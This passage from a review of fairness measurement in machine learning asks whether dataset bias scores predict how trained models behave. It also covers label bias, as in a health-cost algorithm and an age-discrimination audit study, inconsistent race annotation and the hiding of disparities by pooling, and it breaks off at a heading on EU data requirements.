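In one of their examples, the cost of complying is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the mean is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. If the TPR is 50 percentage points higher than the FPR and a favourable decision is worth 2 to everyone, 84% of the first group will comply but only 50% of the second. To raise the second group's compliance to 84%, the institution would have to make a favourable decision worth 4 to that group's members.

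So the statistical criteria agree, but people in different groups receive different rewards for the same decision. Penn and Patty proved that these unequal rewards are unavoidable if complying is harder throughout one group. If the levels of difficulty in the two groups overlap in the right way, the criteria can agree with equal stakes. They note that institutions already vary the stakes in some cases, such as by basing fines on income, though many people who accept that would object to fines that depended on race or sex.

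The approach also works only for behaviour that people can still change. It might suit tax audits or safety inspections, but Penn and Patty exclude medical diagnoses and past crimes. It would not help with a dataset like Adult, whose labels record what people had already earned.

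## Whether measures of a dataset predict how trained models behave

The conflicts between definitions of fairness follow from arithmetic, but we need experiments to find out whether a dataset's score predicts how models trained on it behave. This matters to anyone who has to make decisions before a model exists, such as a hospital choosing which records to buy.

A developer may want a fairness score to choose which version of a dataset will produce the fairest model. A buyer may want one to compare datasets from different sellers, and a patient or regulator may want one to predict how unfair a particular model will be. There is fairly good evidence that a score can help the developer, but only thin evidence that it can help the buyer. For the patient or regulator, most of the evidence suggests it can't.

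### Versions of one dataset

Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) ran the most direct test, in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*. They calculated the disparate impact ratio and the difference in base rates for both the labels in the training data and a trained model's predictions. Their five datasets, including Adult, gave eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. For each combination they trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, to random forests, which combine many decision trees. They repeated everything 50 times with different random splits of the data, for a total of 1,600 rounds.

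The models were trained on random samples of the training data, which gave versions of the dataset with different scores. Each sample contained 60% of the data, the smallest size at which most models performed about as well as with all of it. The scores for the labels and for the predictions mostly rose and fell together across these samples, but this link mostly disappeared when the models were trained on all the data.

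Shome and colleagues think that models with enough data can learn to get around some of the bias in it. A simpler explanation is that the 50 versions hardly differed. Their copy of Adult had 45,222 records, and in random three-quarter samples of a table that size, the 19.6-point gap between men and women would typically vary by only about 0.2 points. Models can vary by more than that just because they start from different random settings, so there was almost no difference between versions for the dataset score to predict. In a table of 1,000 people, the size of the study's German credit dataset, the variation would be about seven times as large, which fits the study's finding that the link was stronger in the smaller datasets.

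The result also covers only independence, because both measures compare how often groups get the positive label or prediction. A model can do well on both and still be wrong about everyone in one group, as the first learner was in the invented dataset of test scores.

When Shome and colleagues varied the number of features instead, they found no clear link, because neither formula uses the features. Adding marital status to a table may produce a very different model, but the table's score will stay the same. The researchers therefore recommend measuring fairness before and after training whenever the features change.

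This is reasonable evidence for using a dataset score as a warning, but not for treating a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 as safe. If a bank retrains the same kind of model every month on new applications with the same columns, a sudden fall in the ratio is worth investigating before the next model goes into use.

### Missing people and wrong labels

A developer who finds two faults in a dataset also needs to know which to fix first. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged training data and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. In some experiments they removed people from the disadvantaged group, and in others they kept everyone but changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. The table gives the gap between groups in true positive rates, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

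| Dataset and attribute | Undamaged | 80% of the group removed | 20% of its positive labels switched | 80% of its positive labels switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 52 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 37 | 43 | 62 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| Crime, race | 33 | 30 | 39 | 62 |
| Newer census data, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 7 | 10 | 22 |
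| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 3 | 9 | 40 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 21 |

Removing most of the group barely mattered, whereas wrong labels often did a lot of damage. Dataset scores can suggest the opposite. Removing 80% of the women from Adult's training records would cut their share from 33% to 9% and the effective number of groups from 1.89 to 1.35. Switching a fifth of the women's positive labels would only lower the disparate impact ratio from 0.36 to 0.29. These scores would probably make the missing women seem the bigger problem, but the switched labels did far more harm in the experiment.

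Removing women from the data may have mattered so little because about 2,000 would remain, and much of what predicts a high income is probably the same for both sexes, so a model can learn most of what it needs from the men. When Ceccon and colleagues removed every woman, the gap rose to 21 points. Having too few people from one group could do much more damage if the patterns in the two groups are opposite, as in the invented dataset.

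The finding also applies only to training data. Measuring a gap between groups still requires enough people from each group in the test data, and Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, well-labelled records from disadvantaged groups for testing.

Wrong labels widened the gap between groups more when a model could easily tell the groups apart. To measure how easily it could, the researchers trained a classifier to guess people's sex from Adult's other columns and calculated its AUC, the chance that it scores a random member of one sex above a random member of the other. The AUC is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect classifier. It was 0.93 with 13 features and fell to 0.56 as they removed the features most closely related to sex. Switching women's labels then widened the gap much less. When a model can't tell women from men, false labels for women lower its predictions for everyone,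 so the gap is smaller even though the labels are just as wrong. With the COMPAS data, switching every positive label in the disadvantaged group left a gap of 15 points, slightly smaller than before, because the model had become worse at finding positive cases in both groups.

The full version of the study, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), proposes "data bias profiles" that would record these faults together and help developers choose a repair. A profile is better than a single score because the damage depended on how the faults were combined. But the researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had switched them, and someone buying a dataset wouldn't have that information.

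### Removing clues about the group

Clues about sex may make label bias worse, but Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that removing them can create new unfairness. They removed the clues from a model's internal representation (the numbers it converts each record into before making a prediction), not from the dataset itself. Their aim was the same as that of Feldman and colleagues, who wanted to clean a dataset's columns until nobody could guess the group from them.

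The experiments covered five tables and two chest X-ray tasks. In the main comparison, Parikh and colleagues deleted half of the positive examples from the group with fewer of them, to make the base rates more unequal. They then compared an ordinary model with two others. One had to give both groups the same distribution of representations overall. The other had to do so only among people with the same label. These were the results for Adult:

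| | Ordinary model | Same distribution overall | Same distribution within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for guessing the group | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gap in positive predictions | 40 points | 4 points | 17 points |
| Gap in error rates | 28 points | 40 points | 8 points |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 18 points | 49 points | 40 points |
| AUC for predicting income | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

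Removing the clues overall nearly achieved independence but worsened separation in four of the seven tasks, where the gap in error rates grew. The gap shrank in the other three, COMPAS and the two X-ray tasks. Some loss of separation is expected because the two criteria conflict when base rates differ.

Matching the groups only within each label cut the gap in error rates from 28 points to 8 with little loss of accuracy, although the groups then differed more in how often positive predictions were correct. The method relies on the labels, so if they understate women's incomes, the model will learn that error.

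These results seem to contradict those of Ceccon and colleagues, who found that weaker clues limited the damage, but the two studies differ in their labels. Hiding people's sex helps when the labels for women are false, because the model can't apply the error to women in particular, but when the labels are true, it forces the model to ignore real differences and make new mistakes. A dataset with no clues to people's group could therefore be better or worse than the original, and measuring the clues alone can't show which.

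Parikh and colleagues also trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on populations where the rates increasingly differed. When representations were matched overall, the gap in positive predictions rose from 2 points to 19. When they were matched within each label, the gap in error rates stayed small, going from 5 points to 3. The test kept the mix of people within each group and label fixed, but in real populations that mix may change too. Still, the test shows that a guarantee of equal selection rates can fail when only the base rates change.

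### Diversity scores and hidden shortcuts

Developers of medical models often assume that more diverse data will give a better model. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, tested several diversity measures on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The digits were too easy to be informative, since models trained on each of the nine training sets reached an AUC of about 0.99. For the X-rays, they trained models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on five selections from one Spanish hospital's images. The similarity score in the table measures how alike the images are in patients' age and sex, the angle of the X-ray and the scanner, so a lower score means more diverse data.

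| Training images | Number | With pneumothorax | Average similarity | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86,460 | 306 | 0.69 | 0.796 |
| Women only | 42,823 | 110 | 0.76 | 0.762 |
| Men only | 43,625 | 196 | 0.83 | 0.813 |
| Philips scanner only | 43,047 | 270 | 0.80 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner only | 43,413 | 36 | 0.85 | 0.546 |

The men-only images were the second least diverse but produced the best model. It performed best even on images of women, with an AUC of 0.812, compared with 0.802 for the model trained on everyone and 0.771 for the model trained on women. The test set had only 27 images of women with pneumothorax, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

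The rank correlation between this kind of diversity and the models' performance was 0.4, and most measures of image diversity did no better. The correlation was 0.7 for a measure of how closely the training images resembled the test images, which is some support for caring about representativeness instead. But with only five training sets, only a perfect match between the two rankings would be statistically significant. The models were also ranked by overall performance, and a model can perform well overall while treating groups unequally. The study therefore gives reason to doubt claims that a diversity score predicts a better model, but it is too small to show that no such score could.

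Comparing the images by scanner was more informative. Pneumothorax was nearly eight times as common in the Philips images as in the Imaging Dynamics ones. A model could therefore learn a shortcut, treating the look of an Imaging Dynamics image as a sign of health. The test set had only three pneumothorax cases from that scanner, and the model trained on all the images gave each one an unusually low probability of pneumothorax. A radiology trainee whom the researchers interviewed also named the scanner, rather than the patients' sex or ethnicity, as the main source of diversity.

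A dataset measure could have caught this problem if someone had thought to check the link between scanner and label. G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for such links before training, comes from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration and Johns Hopkins, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026). In a set of medical images, it rated height, width and year of collection as the most likely sources of bias. In a set of health records, it rated the doctor's specialty as a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

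Dataset measures seem useful for listing suspicious features that developers can then test. To find out whether a model uses those features, developers have to examine the model itself, as in the earlier case of a skin-cancer model that produced 40% more false positives on images with a clinician's pen marks.

### Comparing different datasets

Comparing datasets as a buyer would is harder, because two datasets can differ in their sources, size, labels and features all at once. The largest study of this kind, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), examined 131 CLIP models, which match images with text. The models had 55 designs and were trained on 26 datasets. The study used 26 tests of association, which check, for example, whether a model places one social group closer than another to pleasant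 words. The choice of dataset predicted a model's bias better than any other choice made in training it, and the model's design had very little effect.

This is strong evidence that the data matter, but it doesn't show that anyone can calculate the bias in advance, because the predictor was which dataset a developer had used, not a score computed from its contents. To use the finding, a buyer would need to look at models others had already trained on the same dataset, which is possible for a popular public collection but not for a new set of hospital records.

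Scores for other qualities could mislead the buyer about bias. Ghate and colleagues found that models tended to be more biased when their training datasets had been built with sophisticated filters meant to improve performance. Models that performed better on downstream tasks were also often more biased, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

In a study of facial expression recognition, Hosseini and colleagues scored four face datasets for bias by averaging seven measures over age, gender and race. On a scale from 0 to 100, the scores ranged from 27.9 for the least biased dataset, Fer2013, to 30.4 for the most biased, AffectNet.

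That range is narrow, and the measures behind it give very different results. For race in AffectNet, a measure of how much the groups' label distributions differ came to 0.9, while a measure of how much a person's race reveals about the label came to 84.3. These figures are hard to reconcile, because race can't reveal much about the label if every group has nearly the same mix of labels.

Another of their experiments reversed the ranking. They trained a model on three of the datasets and tested it on the fourth. With AffectNet left out, accuracy fell from 57.0% on the other three datasets to 45.9% on AffectNet. With Fer2013 left out, accuracy rose from 54.1% on the other three to 71.2% on Fer2013. Hosseini and colleagues took this as a sign that Fer2013 has more built-in bias than AffectNet, although they acknowledged that some expressions are harder to recognise. They didn't compare the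 fairness of models trained on each dataset separately, so their experiments don't show whether either ranking predicts a model's fairness.

Whether bias against a small group shows up can also depend on the measure. In one constructed example, everyone in a group that makes up 5% of a dataset has the same label, while the other 95% of people are evenly divided between two labels. A measure that weights groups by size gives 0.09, and one that weights both groups equally gives 0.50. If the larger group instead has a single label and the smaller group is evenly divided, the first measure rises to 0.54 and the second stays at 0.50. A buyer who saw only the first measure might wrongly conclude that the original dataset was nearly free of bias.

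### Bias that fades with further training

Many developers now take a model that someone else has pre-trained on a huge general collection and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A score for the huge collection is useful to them only if the biases the model learned from it remain after fine-tuning.

Biases often don't carry over predictably from pre-training to the final model. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reduced the bias in pre-trained language models and then fine-tuned them for two classification tasks, but this did little to make the final classifiers less discriminatory. Biases in the fine-tuning dataset explained the remaining disparities better than biases in the pre-trained models did, which suggests that developers should examine that smaller dataset first. Repairing it wasn't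 simple, though, because changing how often certain words or groups appeared together in it had little effect on models that had been pre-trained.

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared bias inside 19 language models with bias in tasks such as detecting hate speech and completing sentences. The correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73 for toxicity and sentiment. For stereotypes, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant.

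Part of the problem was that the measures concerned different things. The internal measure of stereotypes was StereoSet, one of the benchmarks in which Blodgett and colleagues found many faults. For toxicity, one internal measure compared groups by their association with pleasant and unpleasant words. When Cao and colleagues replaced these with toxic and non-toxic words, most of the correlations with the toxicity tasks rose, and the one for gender bias in generated text reached 0.91. Many of the others were still too weak to rule out chance. The weak results don't prove that bias fails to carry over, but they show that a low score on one test doesn't guarantee a low score on another.

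Similar uncertainty remains for CLIP. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) measured bias in 29 CLIP models and chose ten with similar accuracy but different amounts of bias. They connected each to the same language model and trained the connection to answer questions about pictures and write captions. They then compared bias before and after this step in 28 ways. The strongest correlation was 0.61, and none was statistically significant. With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link, but a strong and consistent one would probably have appeared.

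Their explanation is that the training made the models more alike. The average similarity between them rose from 0.940 to 0.994, where 1 means that two models represent the relations between images identically. The language model stayed fixed, so every CLIP model had to adapt to it, and all ten learned from the same examples. Ghate and colleagues tested CLIP models without this further training, which could also explain why they found such a large effect of the original dataset. A developer who uses CLIP as it is therefore has more reason to worry about its original training data than one who trains it further on a large new dataset.

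Ramos and colleagues also found that a model's measured bias depended heavily on the images used to measure it. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars. Across the 29 models, the correlation between overall gender bias and gender bias on guitar pictures was −0.12. Even a measurement of the model itself may therefore predict poorly how it behaves on a particular kind of picture.

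### Predicting the disparity of one model

The same data can produce models with different amounts of bias, which is the main reason a dataset score can't predict how unfair one model will be. Hosseini and colleagues trained seven models on the same 404,755 faces and averaged four measures of unfairness across age, gender and race. The scores ranged from 14.6 for ResNet to 19.0 for ViT. Both models were fully trained on these faces, so the gap came from their designs and training settings. ViT was also more accurate, averaging 59.2% against ResNet's 54.7%, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have meant choosing the more biased one.

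This doesn't quite contradict the finding that design made little difference to CLIP models. The CLIP study compared models trained on many datasets, so differences in the data could easily outweigh differences in design. The faces study kept the data fixed, so only the design and training could vary. Knowing which dataset a model was trained on may help to predict its bias roughly, but the prediction can still be wrong by enough to matter to the people the model misjudges.

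Hosseini and colleagues give two reasons why a dataset and a model trained on it can differ in fairness. The model's design or training can introduce bias even if the dataset has very little. A biased dataset can also lead to a fair model if the developer corrects for the bias during training, for example by giving some records more weight. They therefore recommend reporting measures of both the dataset and the model, so that people can see where a problem comes from.

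A finished model's level of bias can vary with the settings used to run it. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-2, an older language model, five prompts and generated 100 sentences for each. When they raised the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of sentences with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. They didn't break this result down by group, but a change that large could easily alter a comparison between groups. No score for the training data could account for a setting that a user changes afterwards.

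## Whether true labels and group membership can be known

An auditor who tests a finished model doesn't have to predict its behaviour from the data, but still needs to know each person's correct label and group, which are hard to check. The Adult dataset has columns for both, but its income label may describe a married couple instead of one person, and its race column has no separate value for people of more than one race.

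### When costs stand in for needs

Jacobs and Wallach's example of an accurate but invalid label is the cost of patients' care, which comes from software that chooses patients for an extra-care programme. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied this software in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had unusually good access to the software and could see its inputs, label and predictions, along with medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital.

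The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The label was a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and by that standard the scores were fair. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

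But the medical records showed that at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The software's scores did not reflect this difference because they were based on predicted costs, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would underestimate Black patients' needs.

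To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same records, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

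| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The software's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health and costs, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

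This is strong evidence that a better label can remove much of a model's bias without changing the training method. But the researchers could find the problem only because the hospital had a second record of patients' health, and that record has faults too. Doctors can diagnose a condition only if the patient comes to see them, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, against 4.9 for white patients), so the real gap in health may have been larger than the recorded one. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single, precise way to measure health.

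### Applicants who do not exist

No independent test shows whether an applicant deserved an interview, so the employer's own decision is often the only label. As the two hiring histories showed, nobody can tell from the decisions alone whether they were fair. Social scientists avoid this problem with audit studies, in which they send employers fictitious applications and vary a protected attribute at random. Because they write the applications themselves, they know that the groups are equally qualified on average, so "We're all equal", which is usually an assumption, is true by design in these studies.

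In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used a study of age discrimination that Neumark, Burn and Button published in 2019. The researchers in the 2019 study sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities, for sales staff, administrative assistants, janitors and security guards. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old and otherwise comparable, though their résumés also varied in details such as typing speed, volunteer work and typos. Employers called back the middle-aged applicants 18% less often than the young ones, and the oldest 35% less often.

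Sariola and colleagues merged the two older groups and used the callbacks as labels:

| Age | Applicants | Callbacks | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 13,401 | 2,505 | 18.7% |
| About 50 or 65 | 25,532 | 3,587 | 14.0% |

Without discrimination, younger and older applicants would have the same callback rate, apart from chance. Equalising the rates without changing the total number of callbacks would mean moving about 408 callbacks from younger applicants to older ones. An ordinary hiring dataset couldn't support this calculation, because the younger applicants might have been better qualified. The audit study can support it, but doesn't show which labels to change.

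To choose them, the researchers estimated individual treatment effects. Here, that means the difference that age makes to a particular applicant's chances:

effect of age = chance of a callback if younger − chance of a callback if older

Nobody can observe both chances for the same applicant. With so many features, few younger and older applicants have identical résumés to compare. Sariola and colleagues therefore trained a random forest on all the résumés and used it to predict each applicant's chances twice, once at each age. If the model predicted a 30% chance for someone as a younger applicant and 18% as an older one, the estimated effect would be 12 percentage points.

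They then removed callbacks from the younger applicants who seemed to have benefited most from their age, and gave the same number to older applicants, until the groups' callback rates matched. The aim was to change the decisions that age had determined. However, the published steps select the older applicants whose age is estimated to have hurt them least, which may be a misprint. If the software followed those steps, it probably changed the labels of the wrong older applicants, although it changed the right number of them.

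### Parity that disappeared

Sariola and colleagues used the corrected labels to test a common repair, which deletes older applicants without callbacks from the training data until the base rates are equal. On the full table, that would remove about 6,300 people.

Their main measure was the gap in false positive rates between younger and older applicants. Every model had to select 16% of applicants overall. These were the results for random forests, where a positive gap favours younger applicants:

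| Training data | Test labels | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Equalised base rates | Original | −3.1 points |
| Equalised base rates | Corrected | 4.2 points |
| Corrected labels | Corrected | 1.7 points |

Equalising the base rates seemed to overcorrect slightly in favour of older applicants when judged by the original labels, but it still favoured younger applicants when judged by the corrected ones. With a neural network, the remaining gap was 9.5 points, the disparity of about 10% mentioned earlier for resampled hiring data. Resampling had changed the mix of applicants but not the labels of those who remained. Training on corrected labels reduced the random forest's gap from 4.2 points to 1.7 and lowered its AUC by about one point.

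A small example from the study shows how much the test labels matter. Suppose a model selects 30 of 100 younger applicants whom employers rejected and 20 of 100 older ones, a gap of 10 points in false positive rates. Suppose also that 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them. Correcting their labels turns those 15 selections into errors, so the younger group's false positive rate rises to 45 out of 120, or 37.5%. If 20 of the rejected older applicants deserved callbacks and the model selected 15 of them, those selections stop being errors, and the older group's rate falls to 5 out of 80, or about 6%. The gap is now 31 points, although the model's decisions are the same.

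The discrepancy grew when the researchers resampled the data to double the discrimination. The random forest with equalised base rates then had a gap of −3.8 points by the original labels and 13.3 by the corrected ones. In another experiment, they had 90% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones speak Spanish, a skill employers valued. Correcting the test labels changed the neural network's gap from −11 points to 27. This result is less convincing, because the younger applicants were more likely to speak Spanish, so equal callback rates were no longer clearly the right standard.

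The results also call for caution because the models were weak, with an AUC of less than 0.6 on the original data, when random guessing gives 0.5. The same method corrected both the training and the test labels, so a model may have done better partly by learning patterns the method introduced. An auditor could avoid this problem by comparing how often a model selects younger and older applicants. Since the original applicants were equally qualified by design, independence is the right test, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which individual labels were wrong.

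### Unbiased labels and a biased model

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) showed in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that a biased model does not prove that the labels it was trained on are biased. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They converted the documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and trained a model to predict the scores from them. They then created male and female versions of each application by changing names, pronouns and other signs of gender.

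The model scored the male versions 0.67 points lower on average. It was probably using signs of gender as a stand-in for information the embeddings had missed, such as details of applicants' academic records, that mattered to the officers and was related to gender. Adding more detailed features almost eliminated the bias.

Next, they deliberately biased the labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points. The model's bias closely followed a formula:

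bias in favour of men = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The 0.912 reflects how clearly the embeddings reveal gender. If b is 1, the model favours the male version of an application by 1.15 points. If b is about 0.37, the two biases cancel out and the model looks unbiased despite its biased labels. Testing a model for bias therefore can't establish whether its labels are right. Isley and colleagues similarly argue that missing information could have caused the bias in Amazon's abandoned screening tool, which people usually blame on the company's past hiring decisions.

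When Isley and colleagues replaced the embeddings with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular subjects, the model showed almost no bias of this kind, however much they had biased the labels. Restricting the inputs this way limits the damage from bad labels but doesn't correct them. If the labels undervalue women, for instance, a model could still give too little weight to public service because women do more of it.

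### Who decides what race someone is

Group membership can be as uncertain as the labels. Annotators of face datasets usually assign each person a race by looking at a photo. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) compared four datasets with the same categories: Black, white, East Asian and South Asian. They trained a classifier on each dataset to imitate its annotators, then tested it on the others. The classifier trained on the BFW dataset matched the labels of 90.3% of faces in BFW, but only 64.1% in another dataset, FairFace.

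Khan and Fu tested whether the classifiers disagreed only because they had learned from different kinds of faces. They split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. For three of the four datasets, classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset agreed with one another more than classifiers from different datasets did, although each had learned from only a third of the faces. Khan and Fu concluded that the datasets had conflicting rules for assigning race.

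They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the datasets' classifiers averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black but only 0.62 for those labelled white. Khan and Fu did not take the higher figure as a good sign. They suspected that the datasets shared a narrow stereotype of what Black people look like, so they collected photos of eight ethnic groups, two from each broad region:

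| Region | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| East and South-East Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large. A developer could find that a model works well on faces labelled "Black" and still not know whether it works for Ethiopians.

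Researchers still often rely on appearance to assign people to groups. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for image models, has labels for perceived gender, age and skin tone. The ethnicity and sex labels in *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) come from a single annotator. Other researchers infer groups from annotations that people wrote for another purpose. *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (2023) warns that these annotations can be inconsistent. For example, someone listing the contents of photos might write "woman" for one woman and "person" for another.

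A guess from appearance is sometimes the right measure, though. An employer who discriminates after seeing a photo is reacting to how the applicant looks, so perceived race may predict the employer's behaviour better than self-reported race. Self-reported race is better for finding out whether a product works for people who identify as Black. If a dataset records only "race", users have to guess which measure it contains.

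### A benchmark built on self-report

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a Sony AI dataset of 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. To avoid guessing people's traits, the dataset uses participants' own reports of their age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Companies hired by Sony recruited the participants, who submitted photos of themselves and signed consent forms. Median pay was 12 times the applicable minimum wage, and participants can withdraw their photos at any time and keep the money. Other workers marked the outlines of faces and bodies. Developers may test models on FHIBE but may not train models on it, with a narrow exception for work on reducing bias.

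People's answers about themselves can still be wrong. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, explain that Sony had no way to check participants' answers about age and pronouns, so it accepted them as given. The project also excluded people who did not pass a short English test, as well as residents of mainland China and four American states, including California and Texas.

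Sony asked for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but got too many young people and too few older ones. About 45% of the photos came from Africa and 4% from Europe. This regional imbalance would be a serious fault in a sample of the world's population, but it matters less in a benchmark for comparing groups. The shortage of older people is a bigger problem, because Xiang and colleagues found that models performed worse for older people.

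### How pooling can hide a disparity

Even with reliable labels and groups, the result can depend on which decisions an auditor combines. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The records came from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by how they play online games. Among applicants who reported their race, the software recommended 58.3% of the white applicants and 52.5% of the Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, and the company's own researchers had also found no cause for concern in pooled figures.

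But American guidelines apply to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) met both conditions. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

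Pooling results across jobs can hide differences in how groups are selected. Suppose 100 Black people and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The first employer picks 30 Black and 60 white applicants, and the second picks 60 Black and 30 white applicants. Each group has 90 successes in 200 applications, so the ratio of their pooled selection rates is 1, even though one group's rate is half the other's in each job. Pooling can also create a gap, as it did in Berkeley's admissions, where the difference between men's and women's admission rates disappeared within departments.

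Testing hundreds of positions separately carries the opposite risk, that some will look unfair by chance. The count of 82 is after a correction designed to keep the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without the correction, the count would be 136 positions, or 17.6%.

About 60% of applicants had no race on record, a gap that also affects the bias audits New York City requires. The researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so "one in ten" describes only the positions they could test. The rate of unfair positions among the other 974 could be higher or lower. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total amount of adverse impact. This is plausible for the number of people affected, since they couldn't count anyone whose race was missing, but it may not be true of the proportion of unfair positions.

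### Why subgroups become too small

Dividing people more finely can reveal gaps that pooling hides, but it leaves fewer people in each group. FHIBE has five age groups, six pronoun categories, 20 regions of ancestry and six skin tones, which could combine in 3,600 ways. Its photos cover 1,234 of these combinations, with a median of nine photos each.

If a model is 90% accurate and the test has nine photos of a group, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so even a 20-point shortfall could be chance. The uncertainty is greater if several of the nine photos show the same person. Reducing the standard error to two points would require 225 photos per group, or about 278,000 photos for all 1,234 combinations, 27 times as many as FHIBE has.

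The problem is worse for measures that use only some of the people in a group. In Adult's training records, the true positive rate for women depends on the 1,179 women with high incomes. Dividing them evenly among five races and ten age bands would give 50 groups of about 24. If a model identified 60% of the high earners in one of these groups, the standard error would again be 10 points. Real groups are uneven, so some would be far smaller.

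Collecting more data can help only if the group has more people to include. A company with 200 employees might have three Black women over 60, and no survey of its staff could find more. The company could combine several years of records, but its managers and jobs may have changed over those years. It could also analyze these women as part of a larger group, but that might hide the difference it was looking for.

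### What better records could supply

Much of the missing information can be collected. Hospitals can compare costs with test results, hiring companies can keep separate results for each position, and dataset creators can ask people about themselves and pay them for their time. Someone building a successor to Adult could check incomes against tax records, but it is too late to do this for Adult itself because it contains no names. An employer willing to bear the cost could find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job by hiring a few of them at random.

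Even the best records would lack some other inputs. An audit study can prove that employers discriminated against older applicants as a group, but it can only estimate whether age decided a particular case, because the same person can't apply for the same job at both 30 and 65. Some people will always prefer not to state their race, so a dataset collected with consent will lack that information for them.

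More data also can't determine which racial categories to use or what should count as health, because those choices depend on what the measurement is for. For example, when Obermeyer and colleagues combined health and costs in a new label, someone had to decide how much weight to give each.

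## Whether a law or a technical standard can settle the definition

A law or a technical standard might settle the definition of dataset fairness, since legislators often decide questions that research cannot answer. No experiment shows that adulthood begins at 18, for example, but a country needs a voting age, so its parliament picks one. The European Union's law sets broad requirements for data and leaves the measurements to others, while New York City's law prescribes a single formula.

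### What the EU requires of data

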